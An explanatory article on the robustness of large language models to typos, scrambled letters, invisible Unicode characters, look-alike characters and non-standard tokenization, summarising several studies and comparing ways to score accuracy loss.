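# How language models cope with typos, scrambled letters, invisible characters and junk in their input

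## How text reaches a model, how it gets damaged, and how robustness is scored

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. People make typos in the text they give them, and optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of a page into text, confuses letters that look similar. According to *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares six kinds of damage in the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 model families, inputs in real use usually contain typos or OCR errors. Some people also damage text deliberately, scrambling the letters of an insult or adding invisible characters to it so that an automatic filter misses it but human readers still understand it.

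A model is robust to a kind of damage if its answers are about as good on damaged text as on clean text. Researchers test this with perturbations, which are controlled changes to a text. They take questions with known answers, damage them by a fixed procedure, and count how many the model still gets right. Models receive text in units other than letters, so the result depends on how the damage changes those units as well as on how much of the original text survives.

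### From the keyboard to the model

When someone types "world", the computer stores five numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called a code point. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, Unicode has 150,000 characters, out of 1.1 million possible code points. People write code points in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+", so w is U+0077, o is U+006F, r is U+0072, l is U+006C and d is U+0064.

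The font determines the shape of a code point, and for some code points there is nothing to draw. These invisible characters are part of the file and stay in the text when someone copies it, but they normally don't show on the screen. They include the 256 variation selectors, which are meant to set the appearance of the character before them, for instance whether a heart appears as a plain black symbol or a coloured emoji.

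Files store code points as bytes, usually in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each code point below 128 and two to four for each higher one. The plain English letters are all below 128, so "world" takes five bytes. A single variation selector takes three or four.

Most models receive text as tokens rather than as code points or bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long row of numbers learned in training. All later computation runs on these vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer cuts it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, one vector has to represent both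 the animal and the plural. Similarly, a model that receives "world" as one token does not receive its letters, so it has to learn the spelling from its training data.

The University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe byte-pair encoding, the common method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary. The algorithm starts with a large sample of text, already split into words, and a vocabulary of single characters. It counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare ones remain in pieces. Since the sample determines which words are frequent, a tokenizer built on web pages may even have a token for the common typo "teh", as Altıntaş and colleagues point out.

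Suppose a tokenizer has learned four merges, in this order: o+r, l+d, w+or, wor+ld. Applied to "world", they produce "w, or, l, d", then "w, or, ld", then "wor, ld", and finally the single token "world". If the typist hits p instead of l, the first and third merges still apply to "worpd", but the second and fourth don't, because the l is missing. The model then receives three tokens instead of one, "wor", "p" and "d", and none of them means anything like "world".

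One invisible character does similar harm. A variation selector after the w separates it from the o, so the merge w+or fails. The model gets "w", the selector, "or" and "ld", although the word looks normal on screen. With a selector after every letter, no merge applies. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges and will split the word differently, but the mechanism is the same.

Tokenizers differ in how they handle the selector itself. According to slides from the University of Maryland, GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes rather than from characters, so it can represent any character. A selector without its own token enters as three or four byte tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues found that eleven of fourteen widely used tokenizers keep zero-width characters, another group of invisible characters, as tokens. ByT5, a model that reads raw bytes, receives each zero-width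 character as three bytes. The tokenizers of two multilingual models, mBERT and XGLM, normalise or remove these characters before the text reaches the model.

The fourteen tokenizers also differ in how they handle characters with more than one encoding. The letter é can be one code point, or an e followed by a combining accent. Ten of the fourteen keep whichever form the text contains, so the model may receive different tokens for two strings that look identical. A space can also change the token, since many modern tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space before it. For any given string, though, a tokenizer normally produces one fixed sequence, called the string's standard tokenization.

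### What each kind of damage leaves behind

Broken tokens are a problem for the model. Whether a person or machine could restore the word is a separate question that depends on what happened to the letters.

| Damage | "world" becomes | What it destroys | Can the word come back in principle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | wold | one letter | only by guessing from context |
| Substitution | worls | one letter | only by guessing from context |
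| Swap | wrold | the order of two neighbours | nearly always; there are few candidates |
| Insertion of a letter | worlxd | nothing | yes, once the reader knows which letter is extra |
| Scrambling | rodlw | the order of all letters | usually, unless the letters form another word too |
| Invisible characters | w·o·r·l·d (the dots stand for characters that do not show) | nothing | yes, exactly, by a fixed rule |
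| Look-alike character | wоrld, with a Cyrillic о | the code point, but not the shape | yes, with a table of look-alikes |
| Gibberish between words | hello qzvx world | nothing | yes, once the reader knows which strings are junk |

Deletion and substitution erase information. Removing the r from "world" or the u from "would" leaves "wold", and only the rest of the sentence can show which word was meant. Some errors leave no visible sign because they produce another real word. "World" becomes "word" if it loses its l, and "would" if a u replaces the r. The tokenizer then produces an ordinary token for the wrong word, so a model that makes a mistake here has still read its input correctly.

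Inserting a letter leaves the original ones in place. "Worlxd" still contains all five letters of "world" in order, and deleting the right one of its six letters recovers the word. But it can be hard to tell that a letter is extra. For example, inserting an l into "word" produces "world", which is also spelled correctly. Invisible characters don't create this ambiguity in ordinary English text. Variation selectors don't belong between letters there, so a program can delete every code point in their range and recover exactly what the author typed. Gibberish between words also leaves the words intact, and usually their tokens. However, it lengthens the text and moves the words further apart, and the model must identify which strings to ignore.

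Scrambling changes the order of a word's letters but keeps the letters. The five letters of "world" have 120 possible orders, and hardly any of the other orders spells an English word, so a reader with a dictionary could recover the original. Other scrambled strings fit more than one word, and the reader needs context to choose between them. "Bero" can be "robe" or "bore", "tsolb" can be "bolts" or "blots", and "refib" can be "fiber" or "brief". All three strings come from a scrambled arithmetic problem about a robe, printed as an example in the paper by Zhuo and colleagues whose procedures appear below.

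Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, have a different code point from the character they replace but much the same shape. The Cyrillic о is U+043E and takes two bytes, where the Latin o takes one. A model therefore receives a foreign character in the middle of an English word that looks normal to a human. Chinese allows more substitutions of this kind. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models still recognise disguised abuse, writes the character 加 ("add") as its two components, 力口, or as the similar-looking Japanese signs カロ. Two annotators, shown 572 such forms without context, named the right character in 99.13% of their answers. This is weak evidence about how readable disguises are in the wild, because the researchers had already removed any form that did not look recoverable. It does show that people can read the forms in the test, so illegibility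 doesn't explain a model's failure on them.

Papers do not agree on what to call the different kinds of damage to text. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), "noise" means punctuation marks and digits scattered through the text, while in TokSuite it covers typos, missing characters and spaces, permuted letters and OCR errors. "Insertion" can mean an extra letter, but at the word level the paper on quantized models uses it for a much milder change, adding a word that a second language model predicts from the context.

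### The procedures of Zhuo and colleagues

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, developed ways to damage text with typing errors, scrambling and invisible characters, each at adjustable strength. They tested models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1. The paper appeared in October 2025 and was revised in February 2026.

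Typo-Method picks 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the words in a text that have more than two characters and consist only of English letters. It then edits each chosen word four times in a row, deleting a letter from inside the word, replacing one character with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard, swapping two adjacent characters, and inserting a random letter. In the paper's example, "world" becomes "w0adl", which could result from deleting the r ("wold"), replacing the o with a zero ("w0ld"), swapping the last two letters ("w0dl") and inserting an a.

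So 30-Typo damages text much more than ordinary typos in 30% of the words would. An ordinary typo is one edit, which leaves most of the word intact. Under 30-Typo, an altered five-letter word keeps three of its letters, possibly in the wrong order, with two foreign characters among them. Short words fare worse. "The" loses one letter to the deletion and another to the substitution, which leaves one of its three original letters. Zhuo and colleagues also applied each of the four operations alone, and none lowered accuracy by more than 40%, but applying all four to every eligible word reduced accuracy to almost nothing. A 30-Typo score therefore measures how a model handles badly mangled words surrounded by clean ones, and it should not be read as a forecast of how the model will handle hasty typing.

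Shuffle-Method picks words by the same rule and in the same proportions, then puts all the letters of each chosen word, including the first and last, into random order, so "world" may become "rodlw".

UCC-Inj ("Unicode Control Character Injection") inserts variation selectors after every letter, digit, punctuation mark and space. Unicode does not actually class variation selectors as control characters. The strength is the number of selectors added per character, with one in 1-Inj, two in 2-Inj and three in 3-Inj. Each is drawn at random from all 256 variation selectors. Under 3-Inj, three quarters of all code points are noise, and 100 bytes of plain English grow to roughly 1,280.

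This difference in coverage matters on GSM8K, the test the researchers used, which is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems told as short stories, each with a whole-number answer. Typo-Method and Shuffle-Method skip anything that is not made of letters, so the numerals in a problem stay intact even at 100%, and a model that can no longer read the story can still use the numbers. UCC-Inj also puts selectors between the digits.

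In all three cases, only the problem is damaged. The instruction before it is to put a single integer in a marked box, and only the contents of the box count toward the score. The instruction was in Chinese for the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and in English for Llama. Some models also ran in a thinking mode, where they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

### Measures of robustness

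Let A be a model's accuracy on the clean questions and B its accuracy on the damaged ones. The simplest measure is the absolute drop, in percentage points:

absolute drop = A − B

The relative drop, which Altıntaş and colleagues use, divides the loss by what the model had to lose:

relative drop = (A − B) / A

Zhuo and colleagues' GSM8K scores show how the two behave. All the Qwen3 figures are for non-thinking mode, and DeepSeek-Reasoner is the DeepSeek version that reasons at length before answering.

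| Model and damage | A (clean) | B (damaged) | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, 1-Inj | 94.4% | 88.5% | 5.9 points | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1-Inj | 94.1% | 43.4% | 50.7 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B, 30-Typo | 94.1% | 48.2% | 45.9 points | 49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 30-Typo | 59.0% | 17.2% | 41.8 points | 71% |

The choice of measure hardly matters for the first two rows, because both models start near 94%. By either measure, Qwen3-30B loses about nine times as much as DeepSeek-Reasoner. In the last two rows, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Qwen3-0.6B loses fewer points than the larger Qwen model but a larger share of its score, since it started with only 59 points and lost most of them.

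GSM8K answers are numbers, so a blind guess is almost never right. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, with four options each. In HellaSwag, the model reads the beginning of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU or HellaSwag. The relative drop doesn't account for guessing. A model whose score falls from 58% to 25% is doing no better than chance, but its relative drop is only 57%.

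Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, the paper that introduced the byte-level model H-Net, therefore subtract the chance level g from both scores. Their robustness score is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

robustness score = 100 × (B − g) / (A − g), with g = 25% for HellaSwag

A score of 100 means the damage did not lower performance, and 0 means performance fell to chance. Where chance is near zero, as on GSM8K, the score equals 100 minus the relative drop in percent.

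The correction favors weak models. Hwang and colleagues compared, among other models, a conventional token-based model and a plain byte-level model on HellaSwag questions damaged in five ways. The conventional model averaged 30.9% on the damaged questions and the byte-level model 30.7%, but their robustness scores were 20.2 and 36.9. The byte-level model scored higher because it had reached only 40.5% on clean text, compared with 54.5% for the conventional model, so it had less to lose and kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy. Anyone choosing a model for messy input would therefore want to see B as well as the score. The score also becomes meaningless as A approaches the chance level, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. For a similar reason, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on sorting user requests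 by purpose, concentrates on the 28 with clean accuracy above 30% and treats the changes in the near-random ones as uninformative.

The measures so far compare two totals, and totals can hide a good deal of movement. A model may lose some questions to the damage and pick up others that it had got wrong before. A fourth measure follows the individual questions:

conditional accuracy = (questions right both clean and damaged) / (questions right when clean)

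On SinoGlyphBench, accuracy fell by just 5.0 points over 176,916 pairs of clean and disguised inputs, but conditional accuracy was 75.7%, so the twelve models got wrong 24.3% of the disguised items they had judged correctly in clean form. If clean accuracy was about 65% (roughly what the models scored on a smaller, balanced part of the benchmark), these new errors alone would lower accuracy by nearly 16 points. The models would then have regained about 11 points on items they judged wrongly in clean form but correctly in disguise.

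Many of the judgments were probably unstable to begin with, since the disguise is unlikely to have made those items easier to understand. The task has four labels with unclear boundaries, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately at first. If so, some of the 24.3% would also have flipped under any harmless rewording, and the figure probably overstates the effect of the altered characters. The 5.0 points understate it, at least as a guide to how reliable a single decision is. Wang and colleagues sensibly report both. The gap between the two figures should be small on arithmetic with free answers, because damaged input seldom turns a wrong number into the right one.

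All of these measures miss effects that don't change an answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of six models on French text with small errors, also tracked expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This error was higher than on clean text in 9 of 12 combinations of model and damage intensity, even though overall accuracy fell by at most 1.79 points under the stronger damage. *How Perturbations Propagate* measures how improbable a text becomes to the model and how far the generated output drifts, rather than accuracy. Measures like these detect disturbances long before an answer changes, so they can't be converted into a number of lost answers.

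### Why scores from different studies rarely compare

In the French study, keyboard typos at the stronger setting lowered the six models' scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered the score of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, by 14.7 points. The studies differ in language, tasks and how heavily they corrupt the text, so the larger drop is not good evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking copes worse with typos than the other six models.

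The most common mistake in comparing results is to overlook that papers measure the amount of damage differently. Zhuo and colleagues report the share of eligible words they alter, with four edits in each. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses the share of tokens altered, with one small edit in each, always a neighbouring-key substitution or a doubled letter. SinoGlyphBench records the fraction of characters changed. The paper on quantized models applies damage at intensity levels of 4 and 16.

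If a problem has 40 eligible five-letter words and each word is one token, a 30% rate means 48 edits under Typo-Method and about 12 under the per-token rule. Changing 30% of the characters would mean 60. Even within one study, a higher setting does not always reduce accuracy more. In the French experiments, Google's Gemma-3-27B-it lost less accuracy to keyboard typos at high intensity than at low.

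Studies also differ in how they combine results from several perturbations. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers MMLU and five other multiple-choice tests, groups related perturbations and reports the clean score minus the score under the worst perturbation in each group. If three perturbations lower a model's score by 1, 2 and 9 points, the benchmark records 9, where an average would give 4. The worst case is useful to know, but it grows with the number of perturbations in the group and is not directly comparable to an average.

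TokSuite uses easy questions, each of which more than 70% of its models answered correctly when the text was clean, so that a wrong answer on damaged text is probably due to the damage. On harder questions, a model may be wrong for many other reasons, and it gets fewer right on clean text, so fewer answers can change from right to wrong.

Some studies damage only part of the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues leave the instructions clean, as does the study of retokenization for MMLU and GSM8K. If the instructions were damaged too, a model might solve the problem but lose the point by putting the answer in the wrong format. In programming tasks, the retokenization study damages only the English description of what the code should do, since a typo in the code itself could break the program for reasons unrelated to reading.

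Small differences between models' scores may be due to chance. The comparison of 41 models used 500 requests and a single random draw of typos. With 500 items and an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error of one score is about two points. Testing the same items clean and damaged makes the estimate of the drop somewhat more precise, but a gap of a point or two between models in a test of this size is weak evidence that one handles typos better.

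## Clean text cut into the wrong tokens

A typo changes both the letters of a word and the tokens that the model receives. To measure the effect of the tokens alone, researchers keep every letter correct and change only where the text is split into tokens. For instance, the standard tokenization of "world" is a single token. The vocabulary also contains shorter strings, so the same word has non-standard tokenizations, such as "wor" and "ld", or "w", "o", "r", "l" and "d".

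The number of ways to cut a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) counts them for sentences from a translation benchmark. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, a typical Bengali sentence has on the order of 10^64 valid tokenizations. Only one of these is standard, and a model is trained on hardly any of the others.

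To test other ways of splitting a text, experimenters bypass the tokenizer and give the model a list of token numbers. This generally requires an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, so the results below come from such models. Outside the laboratory, a model can receive text split in unfamiliar ways when developers prune or replace its tokenizer after training. The experiments are also relevant to damaged text, because the tokenizer breaks misspelled words into fragments too.

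### The cost in English

Zhuo and colleagues split the text of the GSM8K arithmetic problems into nonstandard tokens in two ways. The first made every character its own token. The second cut each word at one random point and ran the usual tokenizer on each piece, so "apple" might be cut into "app" and "le", which then become "app", "l" and "e". Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% with standard tokens, 93.5% with random cuts and 91.4% with single characters. Llama-3.1-70B scored 93.6%, 93.2% and 88.3%. In their written reasoning, the models didn't mention the odd tokens or try to rebuild normal ones.

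Zhuo and colleagues describe the random cuts as a two-step problem, in which the model must work out which letters each wrong token contains and then reassemble the word. Even so, random cuts hurt performance less than splitting the text into single characters, probably because one cut leaves most of a word in large pieces, which is closer to the model's training data.

Small models did much worse with single characters. The number in each name below gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

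| Model | Standard tokens | Single characters | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 16% |

The figure for Qwen3-1.7B is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper its clean score is 77.4%, which would make the drop 24%. With either figure, models under two billion parameters lose far more than those over four billion.

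GSM8K is a single, narrow test. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 20 benchmarks, including exam questions, trivia and reading comprehension. Its random method picks uniformly among all tokenizations finer than the standard one, so it usually cuts words into more pieces than Zhuo and colleagues' single cut does. The paper reports retention, which is 100 minus the relative percentage drop in performance, averaged over the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct retained 93.4% of its performance with random cuts and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retained 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, retained 73.1% and 62.0%.

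Results vary widely around the averages. When text was split into single characters, Qwen2.5 lost nothing on DROP, a reading test, but lost 26.6 points on the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. The averages also make the weakest model, OLMo-2, look more robust than it is. Its accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 68.0% to 28.2% with the same splitting. That is 41% of its original accuracy, but guessing alone would get about 25% of the questions right, so its robustness score, which corrects for chance, is only 7.

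The three models rank in the same order by retention as by ordinary accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that stronger models tolerate strange tokens better. Three models from three developers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The Qwen3 results are better evidence, because those models belong to one family and differ mainly in size.

Models generally perform worse when text is split into smaller tokens. Zheng and colleagues varied the token size by running the tokenizer's list of merges but skipping each merge with a set probability, from 10% to 90%. Average performance fell as the number of tokens rose.

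### Tasks that improve

Standard tokens are not always the best ones for the job. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected different cuts to help, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Standard tokens | Other cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
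| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In the first three tasks, the model received single characters. In arithmetic, it received digits in groups of three counted from the right. Llama's tokenizer counts from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Counting from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", which matches how people write 1,000,000. The last group then always counts ones, the group before it thousands, and so on.

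Single characters help with letter counting but not with spelling in general. On CUTE, which tests models on the spelling of their tokens, the same Llama model lost 15.3 points when its input was split into single characters.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* describes another use for the variety of cuts. The method cuts one prompt in k different ways, generates one answer from each version without random sampling, and counts the problem as solved if any answer is right. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the share of solved problems rose with k on arithmetic and programming tests. It also rises when a model gets several tries at the standard prompt, so the increase alone doesn't show robustness. However, some tasks in HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, were solved only with non-standard cuts. The method could also lower performance on easy problems.

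### When models acquire the tolerance

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a base model to continue all kinds of text, then instruction-tune it on pairs of requests and responses. Zheng and colleagues gave OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 models from successive stages of training prompts split into single-character tokens, and checked the spelling, grammar and overall quality of the answers. The base models did badly, and at most 31.7% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with the first round of instruction tuning.

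They tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B themselves and varied the procedure to find out what in that round mattered. With normal tuning, the spelling score reached 0.786. It fell to 0.070 when they joined each request directly to its response, with no marker between them. When they kept the markers but replaced the request and response with two halves of one response, the score was 0.181. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked in place of the usual chat markers. So a high score required both a visible boundary and two texts that were separate turns.

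Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model recognises the words but treats the strange tokens as misspellings. Because it is trained to continue text in the same style, it then writes misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request looks. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by asking it to repeat words split into non-standard tokens. The base version succeeded on 90.8% and the instruction-tuned version on 92.0%. When asked which of two strings was misspelled, a real misspelling in standard tokens or the correct word in non-standard ones, they chose correctly 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both results fit the explanation. The base model, then, can already recognise the words, and instruction tuning adds the ability to write a good answer.

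The retokenization study traced recognition back through pretraining. It compared the internal state of OLMo-2-7B at the last token of a HumanEval prompt, with and without non-standard cuts. If h⁰ is the vector at some layer for the standard prompt and h that for the recut one, the displacement is

x = h − h⁰

A model unaffected by the cuts would have x = 0. At a cutting probability of 0.5, the average displacement and its variance both shrank considerably over pretraining, but neither reached zero. The average grew only in the last layer, which differs from the layer before it only by a rescaling step. Typos produced a similar pattern in the average, so some of what the model learns about odd tokens may also help it with misspelled words.

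On HumanEval, the failure rate with non-standard tokens fell early in pretraining and again at the start of instruction tuning. The failure rate with standard tokens fell at the same times. Because the model also became much better at programming when instruction tuning began, the retokenization study can't show that instruction tuning adds a special tolerance for non-standard tokens.

### Other languages

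English is a favourable case. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi published results for 27 languages on six tasks, two with short answers and four with multiple choice. They sampled from all valid tokenizations of the whole prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, and averaged over five random draws. The relative drops were:

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
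| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, the same Llama model lost about 12% and 21%. The choice of tasks and the recutting of the instructions may explain part of the difference. The table also makes the link with strength less clear, because Gemma had the highest accuracy on standard tokens but lost more than Qwen3-8B when every character was its own token.

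Longer input doesn't explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test, a translated set of science questions, with non-standard tokenizations within 5% of the standard length. For versions no shorter than the standard one, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages. English only went from 88.0% to 87.9%, so a study confined to English would have missed the effect. French gained slightly, while Hungarian fell from 78.9% to 71.1% and Arabic from 78.3% to 73.0%.

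Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the number of tokens per word in the standard tokenization. Changing the tokenization tends to hurt more when the tokenizer already cuts words finely, but this trend has a limit. Qwen's standard tokenization of Gujarati is almost character by character, so splitting the text into single characters barely changed its input, and its score fell only from 54.3% to 52.8%. That small loss is little evidence that Qwen tolerates changes in tokenization. Gemma, which uses longer Gujarati tokens, fell from 60.8% to 50.3%.

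Larger models were more robust in these languages too. On translated arithmetic problems, random cuts reduced accuracy by 21.1% in relative terms for Qwen3-4B and 16.2% for Qwen3-14B, although both solved about 45% of the problems with standard tokens.

Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned a model on English questions, giving it each question in up to 30 tokenizations. They call this an effective remedy, but their figures support a weaker claim. Across all languages, the best version raised accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2% on single characters, but also from 78.3% to 81.8% on standard tokens. The relative drop in accuracy under random cuts was 8.5% before and 8.6% after. Training the model on 30 identical standard copies of each question gave 67.9% on single characters and 81.2% on standard tokens, so most of the gain came from extra practice on the questions.

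### How far one edit disturbs the tokens

The letters are correct in all these tests. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, August 2026) measures how much real damage to the text disturbs the token sequence. It uses token edit distance, which counts the token changes between the clean sequence and the damaged one. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas replacing one character usually adds new ones.

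Replacing 10% of a text's characters produced a token edit distance six to ten times as large as deleting 10% of its words. Much of this gap arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so the same percentage means more edits. A single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while a single word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7, so the ratio per edit is closer to two or three.

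A larger change in the tokens doesn't produce a proportionally larger change in the output. Tao and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after clean and damaged text, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. At the 10% rate, the divergence was 0.30 for character noise and 0.17 for word deletion. Character noise changed the tokens six to ten times as much as word deletion did, but it shifted the output less than twice as much. At equal token edit distance, a word edit moved the model's representation about three times as far as a character edit. This makes sense because deleting a word can remove meaning that could still be recovered from a misspelled one.

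Tao and colleagues' central claim is that tokenizers make models respond differently to the same typos. Across 18 language models, responses to word deletion were nearly identical, with a spread of 2.0% around the mean, while character noise gave a spread of 4.8%. The difference was larger in nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for search. Their spread was 2.2% for word deletion and 14.2% for character noise. Among those with the same tokenizer, the spread under character noise was only 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Tao and colleagues then replaced characters in blocks, keeping the total number the same. Longer blocks disturbed fewer tokens, and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. These results are good evidence for the claim, but weaker evidence about how much of the total harm comes from the tokenizer.

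Training on damaged text, known as augmentation, reduced the harm without changing the tokenizer. After Tao and colleagues trained the upper layers of several language models on noisy text, the divergence under 10% character noise fell from 0.30 to 0.17, while the response to word deletion barely changed. The models also became less alike, as their spread under character noise rose from 4.9% to about 12%. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 19% on classifying film reviews with 30% noise and did no worse on clean ones.

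### How much of the harm comes from tokenization

The English results suggest that splitting tokens does little harm, so tokenization does not explain the damage done by noise. Qwen3-30B loses 2.7 points on GSM8K when it is given single characters. It loses 50.7 when one variation selector is added after each character, which also leaves the letters in separate tokens. If the effects of the splitting and the selectors simply added up, the splitting would account for about a twentieth of that loss. A moderate increase in input length does not explain the damage either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 84.0% with filler text added and 70.6% with keyboard errors.

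The inference fails for very small models, since splitting alone cut Qwen3-0.6B's score by more than half. It is doubtful for languages such as Hungarian and Arabic. It also fails for large models in English when a noise character and a real letter end up in the same token.

Suppose a typist writes "worlxd" and the tokenizer splits it into "wor", "lx" and "d". To recover "world", the model has to use the l in "lx" and ignore the x, which requires information about which letters the token contains. None of the experiments with clean text require this, because their tokens joined together spell the word. If every character had its own token, the model could skip the x.

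Zhuo and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they inserted the letter A throughout a text. The extra loss disappeared when they made each character its own token. The damaged text was the same in both cases, so the way it was split into tokens must have caused the difference. The same comparison on typos and scrambled words would show how much of their harm comes from the tokenizer, which tests on clean text can't show.

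Tokenization can't explain all of the damage, though. In Tao and colleagues' sentence-similarity test, CANINE, a small model that reads single characters, kept only 70% of its clean score at 10% character noise, while three token-based models kept 53% on average. The models differ in other ways too, but if the tokenizer accounts for the whole gap, it caused 17 of the 47 points that the token-based models lost. The other 30 would remain even with a separate token for every character, because replacing a letter also destroys information.

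## Typing errors

In 2018, Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk reported that both artificial and natural misspellings break neural machine translation. A year later, Danish Pruthi, Bhuwan Dhingra and Zachary Lipton studied misspellings that an attacker chooses to mislead a model, and proposed a word recogniser that corrects the spelling before the text reaches the model. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, this early work mostly covered classification and translation with much smaller models. Recent studies test whether a chatbot can still answer exam questions or solve arithmetic problems. They usually place the typos at random, so their results estimate the effect of careless typing rather than of an attack.

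### Scores with and without typos

*Brittlebench* simulated typos in six multiple-choice tests, leaving equations intact. Each word had a 50% chance of a typo, as did each character, so the text was far messier than a hastily typed message. To check that the questions were still answerable, three experts compared a sample of damaged questions with the originals, and GPT-5 compared 2,400 pairs with typos, missing function words, or merged or split words. GPT-5 found only five pairs in which the damage had removed something needed for the answer.

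| Model | Clean | With typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 points | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 points | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 points | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 points | 11% |
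| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 points | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 points | 21% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost the fewest points. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost as many as Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Size helped only a little within the Qwen family, where the model with eight times as many parameters lost 1.7 points less.

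Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested much milder damage on MMLU. They chose a share of the words in each question and put one typo in each, which could be a swap of neighbouring letters, a hit on a neighbouring key or a mistake in capitalisation. They left numerals and instructions alone and averaged the scores over five random placements of the typos. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.1% on clean questions, 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words and 68.8% with typos in 75%. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%.

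GPT-4o mini's score fell by 7.3 points with typos in 5% of the words, and by only 6.1 more with typos in 75%. In a 40-word question, the first two typos would do more harm than the next 28. The models may have partly memorized MMLU's questions in training, so that a small change in wording was enough to disrupt their recall. Suresh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that appear in training data. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 points there, less than half of its loss on the ordinary MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.4 points, less than it had lost on MMLU with typos in only 5% of the words.

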